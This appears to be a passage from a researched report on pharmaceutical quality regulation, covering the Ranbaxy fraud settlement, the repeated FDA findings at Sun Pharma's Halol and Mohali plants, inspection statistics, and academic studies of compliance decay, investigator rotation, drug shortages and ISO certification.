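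The criminal case ended in May 2013, when a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges (Skadden, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). It admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs from Paonta Sahib and Dewas, failing to file required reports, and making materially false statements to FDA. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, with $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). The Associated Press (2013) reported that the adulterated batches included generic versions of an antibiotic and of drugs for severe acne, epilepsy and nerve pain.

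False data are harder for a CAPA system to catch than poor investigations, because reviewing the records does not reveal them. A stability file that reports passing tests at three, six and nine months looks the same whether the laboratory ran the tests on schedule, ran all three in one afternoon, or ran none. An auditor could read every such file and find them in good order, and an effectiveness check based on the same laboratory's results would pass. Someone has to compare the file with evidence its author did not control, such as an instrument's log, the number of samples left in storage, or an employee's account. The government had a whistleblower's help against Ranbaxy, in a suit filed in April 2007.

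Ranbaxy also admitted to a simpler violation. A law firm's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, says the company kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after it had failed stability testing. A reviewer with access to the test result could have caught the problem.

The company's other plants still had problems after the decree. FDA inspected the Mohali plant twice in late 2012 and banned its drugs in September 2013. It then inspected Toansa, another Indian plant, issued a Form 483 on 11 January 2014, and barred the plant from supplying the US market twelve days later. At Paonta Sahib, 27 months had passed between the 2006 warning letter and the import alert. The findings may not have been equally serious, but a decree also gives FDA a court order to enforce, so the agency does not have to start again with a warning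 letter and wait for the reply.

### Who chooses the outside expert

Under the decree, Ranbaxy had to hire the expert and the auditor itself, so it chose and paid its own examiners, much as a firm seeking ISO certification does. If Ranbaxy believes that the data from a suspect plant made no difference to FDA's approval of a drug, the *Ranbaxy consent decree agreement* (2012) requires the expert to certify this to FDA. Ranbaxy may then petition FDA, which makes the determination. The expert therefore gives evidence to a regulator that can disagree and can send its own investigators to the plant, whereas an ISO certification body makes the final decision itself.

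Outside help is weaker when the firm seeks it voluntarily. In a warning letter, FDA usually recommends hiring a consultant and adds that executives remain responsible for the result. The consultant works for the firm, and the firm tells FDA what the consultant found. Sun had already tried using a consultant in this way at Halol.

### Halol

FDA inspected Sun's Halol plant in September 2014 and found leaking ceilings in manufacturing areas, weak protection against microbes and poor investigations of failed tests (*Sun Pharmaceutical Issued Warning Letter for Microbial Violations*, Pharmaceutical Technology, 2016). The agency stopped approving new products from the plant. Sun spent the next year on improvements, with outside consultants, new equipment and training (*Sun Pharma smacked by FDA warning letter for leaky ceiling, contamination risks*, Fierce Pharma). It also sent FDA four responses.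 FDA judged that the responses lacked sufficient corrective actions and issued a warning letter in December 2015. Sun replied that it had a "robust remediation process" under way and was investing heavily in automation and training (quoted in Brennan, 2015, *FDA Warns Sun's India Plant Over Sterility Concerns*).

In the 2016 reinspection, investigators made nine observations, some of them repeats, and saw buckets collecting water from leaks in an area they had raised with the firm two years earlier, according to Pharmafile's *Sun Pharma's Halol plant's leaky roof irks FDA*. Another reinspection in February 2018 produced only three observations, according to Generics Bulletin's *Sun is still struggling with faults at Halol*.

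In June 2018, FDA moved Sun Pharma's Halol plant to "voluntary action indicated", the middle of its three inspection outcomes. Sun's shares rose more than 8 per cent that day, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Drug Regulator Clears Sun Pharma's Halol Plant*. BioPharma Dive noted that Halol had at one point brought in about a fifth of Sun's US revenue. A few days later, Sun announced that FDA had closed the inspection and considered the issues in the 2015 letter addressed.

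Sun learned this from the establishment inspection report, the investigators' full account of a visit, which a firm receives when FDA closes the inspection. FDA can also send a close-out letter, which formally ends a warning letter once the agency has verified the corrections, usually by reinspecting the plant. Either document is much better evidence than a firm's own statement that it has finished. But both cover only the violations FDA had listed, as they stood at the time of the inspection, and a plant can receive either one with minor observations still open. Later in 2018, FDA inspected Halol again and issued six new observations, which Sun did not describe, according to Medical Dialogues.

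The next inspection with a published account began in April 2022. FDA's *Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd. MARCS-CMS 636199* (2023), which amends a warning letter from December 2022, describes water leaking from a service floor into the ceiling above a sterile filling area. Sun sealed the gaps but did not check thoroughly enough for mould and water damage afterwards. The plant had also failed a media fill, the trial run with nutrient broth, in November 2021. Sun stopped making the drug on that line the same month, but waited more than five months to recall the batches it had already sold.

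FDA's third example concerned a thick, oily testosterone injection. Sun had found fine metal particles in the vials and traced them to friction wearing away parts of the filling machine. It said the damaged parts could not be repaired and that it had taken them out of service. About two years later, its master batch record still listed them as approved equipment. FDA also found that Sun had used a related part to fill many batches. Sun replied that this part had been reconditioned, although its staff had told investigators that reconditioning was impossible.

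FDA placed Halol under import alert on 7 December 2022. In its letter to the firm, FDA (2022) exempted fourteen medically necessary drugs, including cancer treatments and the heart drug digoxin, because a ban might have caused shortages. It recommended that an independent third party certify every exempted lot after reviewing the manufacturing records, electronic test data, deviations and monitoring of the sterile areas. Each lot would also be tested in triplicate. FDA did not name the third party or offer to appoint one. The exemptions show that an import alert is a weaker threat when many patients depend on a plant, because it is harder for FDA to block the plant's drugs.

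### The same metal particles again

Investigators returned to Halol in June 2025. In a Form 483, FDA (2025) marked poor sterile technique, inadequate environmental monitoring and inadequate media fills as repeats from the 2022 warning letter. Since January 2024, four filling lines had together recorded 87 instances of microbes in the most critical zone, where the sterile drug is exposed, and ten batch rejections linked to environmental monitoring. Sun had already stopped production on two of the lines. FDA objected that Sun's investigations frequently failed to find where the microbes came from, though detecting them is partly a sign that monitoring works.

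The metal particles are the most instructive part of the form, because Sun had done much of what a good corrective action requires. It had found the cause on one line in 2020. After FDA's 2022 findings, it assessed the equipment on all its sterile lines and found similar equipment in another block, but did not replace it. In March 2024, black particles appeared in a batch from that second block. Sun blamed the way staff had dismantled the machine, so it revised the procedure and gave interim training. More particles appeared in July and August, which Sun attributed first to a wavy surface on a part and then to scratches from friction. It began using replacement parts in September 2024, four years after it first identified the cause.

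If an auditor had asked in 2023 whether the firm had extended its investigation to other lines, the firm could have produced a risk assessment with the right conclusion. The auditor would have found the problem only by also asking whether anyone had since changed the machines. Throughout the three investigations, the plant kept filling vials on the line and releasing batches to the US market. These were presumably exempted drugs, in which case an outside reviewer should have certified them. That reviewer's task was to decide whether each lot could ship, and a lot can pass while the machine that filled it continues to wear.

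Sun had also repaired leaks before, but on 12 June 2025 investigators watched liquid drip from cracks in the ceiling of a refrigerated chamber, through what looked like colonies of mould and bacteria, onto stored stability samples. FDA had recorded water in its findings in 2014, 2016, 2022 and 2025. The leaks were in different places, and some were probably unrelated. Each repair may well have stopped its own leak. If the leaks have a common factor, it would be how the company maintains an ageing building, which patching a ceiling does not change.

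FDA also recorded that operators worked much more slowly while investigators watched, which bears on what any inspection can establish. They took 3 hours and 9 minutes to get from unwrapping the installed equipment to the start of filling, compared with 51 minutes on two earlier batches of the same product. Staff could not explain how they had worked so fast on the earlier batches using the slow, controlled movements that sterile filling requires. The operators probably took more care during the inspection because they were being watched, though inexperience or nerves could account for part of the difference.

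In September 2025, FDA gave Halol its worst classification, official action indicated. Singh reports in *Sun Pharma's Halol plant gets OAI classification from US FDA inspection* that the import alert stayed in place. The plant was still waiting in May 2026, when an analyst asked whether FDA would reinspect it that year, according to Sun Pharma's *Q4 FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The chief operating officer said he could not predict that, but that the company's sites were ready for an audit "24/7". Sun had promised "24x7" compliance when FDA cleared the plant in 2018.

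Sun's chairman, Dilip Shanghvi, told analysts on the same call that the generics business was not getting approvals because of the compliance problem. Even so, the annual report containing Sun Pharma's *Message from the Executive Chairman* (2026) shows overall revenue up 11.9 per cent and net profit up 5 per cent in the year to March 2026, although US sales of finished drugs fell by 0.9 per cent. The managing director's message in the same report lists returning the company's facilities to full compliance as a priority for the following year. Sun is also building a new plant for sterile drugs in another Indian state, which Shanghvi said was partly for compliance and partly for capacity. A new building may be the more realistic corrective action for some of Halol's faults, but it would not by itself change how operators behave.

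### Mohali's six good years

Ranbaxy owned the Mohali plant when FDA issued Forms 483 there in September and December 2012. A year later, FDA declared the plant in violation of the consent decree and placed it under import alert. Sun took over in March 2015. An inspection in November 2016 ended with another Form 483, but in March 2017, three and a half years after the import alert, FDA sent a letter allowing the plant to resume operations.

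FDA lists no further action at Mohali until 4 May 2023, when it sent Sun a non-compliance letter under the decree. The decree still applied to the plant more than eleven years after Ranbaxy, its previous owner, signed it. PTI's *Sun Pharma Addresses USFDA Issues at 3 Plants*, from July 2025, lists Mohali, Halol and Dadra as Sun facilities with unresolved FDA problems. FDA's latest warning letter about Dadra repeated observations from 2017 and 2019, according to RAPS's *FDA again warns Sun Pharma over Dadra facility*.

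Mohali is therefore only a qualified example of recovery. FDA's list does not record whether the plant's equipment, staff or range of products changed between 2013 and 2017. Only the change of owner is certain. A buyer has an advantage because new managers can call the old investigations inadequate without admitting a mistake of their own. But Sun was struggling with Halol in the same years, so its management can hardly explain all of Mohali's recovery.

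### Comparing the three

Halol was cleared three years and nine months after the inspection that started its troubles. Mohali waited about four and a half years from its Form 483 in September 2012 to the letter that let it resume operations. Both plants had to satisfy investigators on site, which they could not have done with paperwork alone, so the improvements were probably real. But Halol had another damaging inspection less than four years after it was cleared, and Mohali received a non-compliance letter about six years after it was allowed to resume.

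The dates are not enough to credit the consent decree for Mohali's longer run, even though Halol was under no court order in 2018. FDA halted most foreign inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, so both plants may have gone uninspected for some of their years without findings. The later findings also don't show whether the first fixes were superficial, or sound but neglected as staff and equipment changed. There is some evidence of new faults at Halol as well, because metal shed by a filling machine has little to do with a leaking roof.

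FDA could reconstruct the history of the metal particles at Sun's Halol plant from the company's own investigations, which named the cause, the date and the equipment. Halol lacked someone with the authority and money to replace the machines and then check the other lines a year later. At Ranbaxy, by contrast, such follow-up would have been premature because the government first had to establish which of the company's data were true. Outside experts, withdrawn applications and a separate data office were attempts to do that.

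These three cases can't be used to estimate how often promised fixes succeed. They have all been part of one corporate family since 2015, so they are not independent, and they are well documented mainly because things kept going wrong. A lasting recovery ends with a closed file and very little news coverage, so recoveries are the cases most likely to be missing from a comparison like this. FDA also inspects according to risk, so a plant with a bad history gets more visits, and more chances to be caught, than one that has never had a warning letter.

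## Inspection statistics and studies of plants over time

FDA counted 1,309 quality inspections of drug plants in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Its own investigators carried out 1,248, and foreign regulators whose work FDA recognises did the other 61. According to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, 22 per cent ended in no action indicated, 60 per cent in voluntary action indicated and 18 per cent in official action indicated. Voluntary action indicated means the investigators found something wrong but FDA left the firm to correct it without formal measures. Sun's Halol plant received the official action indicated classification in September 2025.

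FDA also counts how often its investigators cite each paragraph of the regulations on Form 483s. In fiscal 2024, the most frequent drug citation was for quality units whose procedures were unwritten or not followed, with 184 citations, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*. Failure to investigate discrepancies, under 211.192, came second with 116. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* reports 243 and 164 citations for the same two problems in fiscal 2025, out of 2,837 drug citations. Missing or inadequate production procedures followed with 162.

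This ranking has long been stable. In *Improving U.S. Drug and Medical Product Quality*, Elizabeth Miller, a senior FDA inspection official, ranks failure to investigate second among drug observations over the past ten years, and third at foreign plants. Device makers have the same weakness. Inadequate or missing CAPA procedures drew 279 citations in fiscal 2025, more than any other fault, and poor CAPA records drew another 63.

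These counts make it unlikely that the published warning letters describe only a few unusual firms, but they measure something narrower than failed corrective action. An investigator who cites a device maker for inadequate CAPA procedures is criticising the system and may not have found a fault that recurred. A drug firm can also investigate thoroughly, choose a fix that doesn't work and avoid a citation for poor investigation.

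The categories can also change. FDA's new device rule took effect in February 2026. In May, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) listed risk management, purchasing and complaint handling among the leading observations under the rule. Investigators are probably now sorting what they find under different headings, since device makers are unlikely to have repaired their CAPA systems in three months.

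### Why the counts are not failure rates

The 164 citations for poor investigations were 5.8 per cent of all drug citations. This does not mean that 5.8 per cent of plants were cited for them, because one inspection can produce many citations. *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections* (Al Azawei, Loughrey and colleagues, 2025) mentions an analysis of 99 inspection reports from 19 countries that contained 1,458 deficiencies, about 15 per report. A plant cited for a dozen other faults adds to the total and makes poor investigation look rarer.

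Citations per inspection are a better measure, though still a rough one. There were about 12 citations for poor investigation per 100 FDA inspections in fiscal 2024 and about 13 in 2025. The citation and inspection counts may not cover exactly the same inspections. Laafon's *What USFDA pharma compliance means for a drug plant* notes FDA's caution that the citation data omit Form 483s prepared by hand.

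Raw citation totals are a poor guide to trends because they rise and fall with the number of inspections. GMP Publishing's *FDA: Inspectional Observations 2021 published* lists only 49 citations for poor investigation in fiscal 2021, when the pandemic was still restricting FDA's travel. That number had more than tripled by 2025, but inspections also rose, from 522 in fiscal 2022 to 972 in 2024, according to RAPS, and then to 1,248 in 2025. Most of the increase in citations between 2024 and 2025 came from extra inspections.

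A larger difficulty is that FDA does not choose plants at random. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* explains that, by law, the inspection schedule must take account of the product's inherent risk and the plant's recall history and inspection record. Some inspections also follow a complaint or other evidence of trouble. This is a sensible use of scarce investigators, but it means the inspected plants are probably worse than the rest.

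The distortion can be larger than it seems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plants have a broken investigation system, and that FDA inspects 220 plants a year using criteria that make it three times as likely to pick a broken plant as a sound one. It will visit about 55 broken plants and 165 sound ones, so a quarter of the inspected plants are broken, compared with a tenth of the industry. If investigators notice the problem at only three in five of the broken plants they visit, they will cite 33 plants, or 15 per cent of all those inspected. This published rate is closer to the true 10 per cent only because the missed problems partly offset the oversampling of broken plants.

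Most plants are not in the inspection data in a given year. FDA's catalogue listed 5,953 manufacturing sites at the end of fiscal 2025, so 1,309 inspections could have covered at most 22 per cent of them. In the previous year FDA inspected 24 per cent of American sites, 28 per cent of Chinese ones and 34 per cent of Indian ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA carried out 36 per cent fewer inspections in fiscal 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had too few investigators.

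The catalogue also mixes very different businesses. Of its 5,953 sites, 1,704 make medical gases such as oxygen, and nearly all of these are in the United States. Filling oxygen cylinders has little in common with filling vials of a sterile injection, so a single failure rate for all the sites would not mean much even if FDA inspected every one.

Regional differences in inspection outcomes are hard to interpret. American plants received official action in 21.6 per cent of inspections, Indian plants in 17.9 per cent and Chinese plants in 8 per cent. FDA found that the American rate was significantly above the world average and the Chinese rate significantly below it. Chinese plants may be better run, but FDA also had different reasons for visiting. Among drug and device inspections together, about 3 per cent of those in China were for cause, meaning that FDA already suspected a problem, compared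 with about 9 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in India. The lower share of for-cause inspections might account for part of the low Chinese figure, but it does not explain why American plants did worse than Indian ones.

An inspection's outcome also depends on the investigator. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *10 companies hit by FDA’s 2025 inspection crackdown*, a congressional analysis of inspection records from 2014 to 2024 found that some investigators identified problems at nearly every site while others rarely cited any. Some of that difference may come from the plants they were sent to, but an earlier project by Jeffrey Macher of Georgetown University and Jackson Nickerson of Washington University also linked results to the investigator. Pharma Manufacturing reported their initial finding that investigators with more training found more noncompliance.

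Plants also have time to prepare. Al Azawei and colleagues say they usually get four to six weeks' notice of an inspection. Simone Pitts, an FDA investigator, told a manufacturing conference that at first "everyone will be on their best behavior", but then staff forget and return to their normal routine. Her colleagues therefore watch a process for much longer than five minutes. The operators who moved slowly at Halol were presumably still on their best behavior.

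The share of plants that investigators cite for the same fault at the next inspection would be a more useful measure of corrective action. But a paragraph as broad as 211.192 covers many unrelated failures, so a second citation under it does not necessarily mean that the first fix failed. To find out, someone would have to compare the two Form 483s, as one can for Halol. Researchers have instead used inspection outcomes, recalls and shortages, which are easier to count across thousands of plants.

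### Decay between inspections

There is little research of this kind. Al Azawei and colleagues searched two medical databases for work on managing manufacturing inspections and found only 14 academic papers, seven of which they rated as low quality. The stronger studies of plants over time appeared in management journals, which such a search can easily miss. Those studies also come from a small group of researchers (Gopesh Anand, George Ball and Enno Siemsen each co-wrote at least two), so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

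The earliest study, *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012), used FDA inspection records from drug plants around the world to examine whether plants keep following their own quality routines. A routine is a repeated task with a prescribed method, such as cleaning a vessel or reviewing a batch record. The study found that adherence tended to decay over time and that an FDA inspection halted the decay. The decay was widespread, but its extent differed considerably between plants.

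Anand's explanation, given in the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, is that people "inevitably get complacent about following steps". An inspection draws attention back to the steps, but the Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school, says the improvement fades with time. Anand thought that companies could do much of the work with better internal inspections, and he did not conclude that FDA should visit every month.

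The model uses the logarithm of time since the last inspection, so the step from one year to two has the same effect as the step from two years to four. If that is the right shape, adherence slips fastest soon after the investigators leave, then more slowly. Anand and colleagues later published an *Erratum* that reversed the sign of one coefficient in their table. That coefficient described how the effect of time differed for plants whose previous inspection had ended in voluntary action, so conclusions about that group drawn from the original table may be wrong.

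Because compliance decays over time, an effectiveness check done soon after a fix may not show whether the fix will last. Suppose a firm responds to a Form 483 by retraining its operators and then watches them for three months, while the training is fresh and everyone remembers the inspection. The operators may follow the procedure perfectly during those months but drift back to their old habits within two years. In that case, an honest check would have given a correct result at the time, but the firm would have closed its file on a problem that later returned.

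Inspectors may also find more after a long gap because four years of production leave more batch records, complaints and equipment changes to examine than one year does. An investigator then has more chances to find a fault, even if the staff are as careful as ever. On the other hand, if FDA returns sooner to plants it distrusts, the plants with long gaps will tend to be the better ones and should do well when inspected. That would make decay harder to detect, so the decay that Anand and colleagues still found is more credible.

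Inspection data cannot easily show why a plant tightens its routines after an inspection. Its managers may have learned something from the inspection, or they may expect the investigators back. The reason hardly matters to a patient taking the drug next month, but it matters a good deal for what the plant does once the pressure stops.

Mergers appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand suggested that a merger distracts people with struggles over who is in charge and whose job is safe, whereas an acquirer is usually a healthier company that brings better quality controls. The Mohali plant's recovery under Sun fits this account of acquisitions. In Macher and Nickerson's early findings, however, sites that had changed hands were more likely to have regulatory problems. The two results are compatible if owners tend to sell plants already in trouble, but that is only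 a guess.

### When the same investigator returns

If an inspection outcome reflects a plant's real state, it should predict what happens afterwards. Ball, Siemsen and Shah tested this on medical devices in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017). They examined 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

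They chose recalls as their measure because the number of violations can fall either when a plant improves or when the investigator stops looking closely. Recalls are "hard to manipulate", Ball said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. That is true for most firms, but a company willing to hide bad results, as Ranbaxy was, can delay a recall for a long time. A recall can also be a sign of vigilance, since a firm has to notice a defect before it can recall a product.

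The statistical method, a Cox proportional hazard model, estimates how various factors raise or lower the risk of a recall at each moment. In simplified form, the hazard at time *t* is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk that changes over time, each *x* is a characteristic of the plant or the inspection, and each β is the weight the data give it. A positive β multiplies the risk. If β is 0.19, for instance, one more unit of *x* multiplies the hazard by e^0.19, or about 1.21, which is a rise of 21 per cent. Ball and colleagues allowed for repeated recalls at the same plant and took account of its recent recalls, its number of products and the risk class of its devices, among other things.

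Inspection outcomes did predict recalls. In the version of the model that uses all the observations, which Ball and colleagues give in an online appendix, the coefficient for a no-action outcome compared with official action is −0.31, which means a recall hazard about 27 per cent lower. If a group of plants with official action had ten recalls, a similar group with no action would be expected to have about seven. Inspections therefore detect real differences in recall risk between plants, but a good outcome falls far short of ruling out a recall.

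The prediction became unreliable as the same investigator returned to a plant. In the same version of the model, each further visit moves the no-action coefficient 0.16 closer to zero. The advantage of a clean outcome falls to about 14 per cent after one more visit and disappears after two. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that outcomes were highly predictive when an investigator saw a plant for the first time and much less so on repeat visits.

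Whatever the outcome of the inspection, the recall hazard was also 21 per cent higher on an investigator's second visit to a plant than on the first, and 57 per cent higher on the third. The estimate for second visits rests on much more data, because the sample contained 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits and 114 fourth or later visits.

Siemsen suggested that plant managers grow familiar with a repeat investigator and relax their standards. Ball also pointed to complacency among investigators. Ball and colleagues tested whether FDA sends the same investigator back to plants already in trouble, in which case the trouble would explain both the repeat visits and the recalls. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection outcome predicted how often the same investigator returned. Makers of the highest-risk devices saw the same investigator more often, but the model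 adjusts for device type.

Other checks also support the main result. The rise in hazard appeared both in routine inspections alone and in inspections that followed up on compliance problems alone. It remained when each investigator's visits were compared only with that investigator's other visits, so it can't be explained by careless investigators making more repeat visits. Across six versions of the analysis, the increase for each further visit ranged from about 16 to 27 per cent. An investigator's experience at other plants had almost no association with recalls, so the problem seems to come from knowing one plant too well rather than from long service.

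It is less clear whether the investigator becomes more lenient. Going easy on familiar people would probably lead to fewer bad outcomes, but Ball and colleagues found no sign that repeat investigators gave official action less often. An investigator might instead keep checking the same things on each visit, and the plant might learn what they are. Outcomes would then look much as before, but FDA would learn less from them about the parts of the plant that the investigator no longer examines. The data are consistent with this account but do not test it directly.

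The outcomes became less accurate, which is evidence against the more favourable possibility that the recall hazard was higher because an investigator who knows the plant uncovers more defects. Such an investigator should also grade the plant more accurately.

Ball and colleagues proposed two remedies. FDA could rotate investigators so that none inspected the same plant twice, or it could just avoid sending the same one twice in a row. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20 per cent, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. That is $8,000 for each recall avoided, which would be very cheap, but the estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, and nobody had tried the policy.

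The appendix gives some reason to prefer the milder remedy. About 73 per cent of repeat visits were consecutive, meaning the same investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and these visits account for the higher hazard. When an investigator came back after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard was lower, by about 40 per cent per visit in one version of the model. There were only 423 such visits, and FDA did not assign them at random. But the pattern suggests that knowledge of a plant is useful when someone else has recently inspected it, and a strict ban on returning would lose that knowledge.

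The data are about twenty years old and concern devices, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for a drug plant in 2026. But the same mechanism could affect any system of repeated audits, including certification bodies that send the same auditor to a client's surveillance audits year after year.

### Whether a bad outcome helps

An official action outcome puts a plant under heavy pressure to change, but it could also lead to a drug shortage. A firm that stops a line to rebuild it makes fewer drugs, and if few others make the same product, hospitals may run short. In 2016, GAO reported a link between unfavourable inspection outcomes and later shortages. An investigator worried about shortages might hesitate to recommend official action against a plant that makes a scarce cancer drug.

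The link does not prove that the inspection outcome caused the shortages. A plant with worn-out machines is more likely both to fail an inspection and to have a breakdown that interrupts supply, so comparing plants that received official action with the rest partly compares bad plants with good ones.

Wang, Ball, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, tried to separate the two using instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects inspection outcomes but has no other connection with shortages. The researcher then uses only the differences in outcome that this factor produces, and ignores those that come from the plants themselves.

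Suppose, as an invented example, that some investigators are strict and others lenient, and that FDA assigns them to plants by lottery. Each group inspects 1,000 plants. The strict group gives 300 official action outcomes and the lenient group gives 100. In the following year, 90 of the plants that strict investigators visited have shortages, compared with 110 of the others. The lottery made the two groups of plants alike at the start, so the 200 additional official actions presumably prevented the 20 additional shortages. The estimated effect is

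(90 − 110) / (300 − 100) = −0.10

or ten fewer shortages for every 100 official actions.

A simple comparison of the same plants could give the opposite result. If 60 of the 400 plants with official action had a shortage (15 per cent), the other 1,600 plants would account for the remaining 140 shortages (just under 9 per cent). Official action would appear to increase shortages even though it was preventing them, because the plants that received it were much worse to begin with.

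The method fails if the outside factor affects shortages other than through FDA's classification. For example, a strict investigator may also write a longer and more useful Form 483, and the plant may fix the problems listed there whatever classification FDA chooses. Researchers would then attribute improvements to the classification that came from the Form 483. They can argue that the outside factor has no such effect, but they usually cannot prove it from the data.

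Wang and colleagues found that official action reduced the risk of later shortages, contrary to GAO's conclusion. Gies Business' *Study: Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (2025) reports that they combined some 20 years of FDA inspection records with shortage data from the University of Utah's drug information service. In the twelve months after an inspection, a shortage was 77.2 per cent less likely if the outcome was voluntary action and 96.4 per cent less likely if it was official action, the more severe outcome.

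The last figure is hard to take literally. If ten plants in a hundred would otherwise have had a shortage, a 96.4 per cent reduction would leave fewer than one in two hundred. Few interventions work that well, and official action often goes to plants with serious problems that take years to repair. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Wang offers a modest explanation, which is that once an inspection reveals a quality problem, the firm usually works on its processes and their consistency, and the plant becomes less likely to fail to deliver.

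FDA's own behaviour may contribute, as its exemptions from the Halol import ban suggest. A regulator that watches a troubled plant closely and makes exceptions for scarce drugs could prevent a shortage even if the plant repaired very little. The plant may also keep up supply without removing the root cause, by using extra checks, overtime or a bigger stock of finished product. And twelve months is short, since Halol's relapse took much longer to come to light.

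Even so, this is the best statistical evidence that enforcement changes what plants do rather than just identifying the bad ones. After voluntary action, a firm decides how much to do, while official action obliges it to respond. If Wang and colleagues are right, that obligation makes a difference. They describe FDA as reluctant to use official action and say it did so at "an exceedingly low rate", although the 18 per cent rate in fiscal 2025 is not especially low. Anand concluded that investigators should not hold back from reporting what they see for fear of causing a shortage.

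### Slips and gaps in knowledge

Pressure works better on some failures than on others. Anand and Mukherjee (2024), in *Learning from failures*, distinguish slip-ups from knowledge gaps. In the ordinary sense of these terms, someone who slips up departs from a procedure that would have worked, while a firm with a knowledge gap does not know what would work. In the invented cleaning case, the operator who cut the rinse short slipped up, and whoever set one rinse time for every vessel had a knowledge gap.

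Inspections are well suited to correcting slips, because the staff already know the right method and the visit reminds them to use it. The decay study by Anand, Gray and Siemsen also measured slips, since it looked at whether staff followed routines and not at whether the routines were any good. Its finding that inspections halt decay is therefore no evidence that inspections correct bad procedures.

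A firm has to learn something new to close a knowledge gap. An investigator can sometimes supply the missing knowledge, as with CareFusion's uncounted spores, but has to notice the gap first. An investigator who has approved the same procedure on two earlier visits is perhaps less likely to question it on the third. This may partly explain why familiarity makes an inspection less informative, although Ball and colleagues did not test this explanation.

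The two kinds of failure also call for different effectiveness checks. After correcting a slip, the firm should check again a year or two later, because people may drift back to the old practice. If the failure came from a knowledge gap, the firm can learn a good deal right away by testing the new procedure under the hardest conditions it is meant to cover, such as the largest vessel and the stickiest product.

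Some of the worst cases fit neither description. Sun took four years to replace the metal-shedding parts at Halol even though it already knew the cause, and the delay was not an operator's mistake. Repeated outside pressure seems the most likely remedy for that kind of delay.

Certification under ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, involves yearly audits, which ought to slow the decay that Anand and colleagues found. FDA inspects plants with and without this certification, so researchers can use its records to test whether the audits have this effect.

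## Certified plants compared with uncertified ones

Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, compared the FDA inspection results of medical device plants that held an ISO 9000 certificate with those of similar plants that did not. Compliance at the certified plants deteriorated over time after certification, despite yearly audits.

Plants that certified early, while the standard was still spreading, complied significantly better than the uncertified plants Gray and colleagues matched them with. Plants that certified later had a smaller advantage over their matches.

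FDA inspections are a good way to compare certified and uncertified plants because the investigator has no part in issuing the certificate and applies federal rules, not ISO's. A plant that passed a lenient ISO audit can still fail the inspection. Compliance is also the first thing a certificate should improve, whereas many studies of ISO 9000 measure profits or growth, which depend on much more than whether staff follow procedures. But a plant can comply well overall without fixing the cause of a particular fault, so the study measures something broader than successful corrective action.

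### What matching can rule out

Comparing all certified plants with all uncertified ones would be misleading. Large exporters, for example, have more reason to seek a certificate and can also afford bigger quality departments. Matching deals with this by pairing each certified plant with an uncertified one that is similar in the ways researchers can observe, and comparing only within pairs.

Suppose plant A makes catheters, has 300 employees and a good inspection record, and obtains a certificate in 1995. Plant B also makes catheters, has 280 employees and a similar record, but never certifies. If A does better than B in later inspections, the product and plant size are unlikely to be the reason. One pair proves little, but an average over many pairs is more reliable.

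Matching can't remove a difference that nobody recorded. For example, plant A may have hired an energetic quality director in 1994 who rewrote the procedures and then applied for the certificate. The director's improvements would then look like an effect of the certificate. Gray and colleagues controlled for several observable factors, so their result is much better than a raw comparison, but it doesn't show whether certification improved the plants or whether plants that were already better were more likely to seek it.

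The result was weaker for late adopters, which suggests that the standard and its audits may not have been the main cause of the difference between certified and uncertified plants. If they had been, they should have helped late adopters about as much as early ones. A natural explanation is that early adopters wanted a better quality system, while many late adopters wanted a certificate that customers had begun to ask for. Another is that uncertified plants had by then copied the practices of certified ones, which would narrow the gap even if the late adopters were just as good as the early ones.

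The deterioration after certification is easier to understand, because a plant prepares hard for its initial audit and the surveillance audits that follow are shorter. The finding agrees with the earlier study of decay between FDA inspections, but Gray and Anand co-wrote both studies, so neither independently confirms the other. Surveillance audits may still be useful, since compliance might have slipped faster without them.

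As Gray and colleagues point out, the two patterns help explain why research on ISO 9000 has been inconsistent. Certification would look valuable in a sample full of early adopters with new certificates, but might show very little benefit in a sample of late adopters certified ten years earlier. The patterns also make the date on a certificate less useful than it looks, because a plant that renewed its certificate last month may have last overhauled its procedures a decade ago.

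### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence linking certification to real improvement comes from research on worker injuries. OHSAS 18001 was a management standard for occupational health and safety, and the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO 9001, it required certain processes but set no level of performance, so a firm could be certified whatever its injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. The researchers examined whether certified workplaces had been safer to begin with and whether they then improved more than comparable uncertified ones. They call the initial difference the selection effect and the extra improvement the treatment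 effect, according to *The Future in Focus*, an account of the research by LRQA, which sells such certificates.

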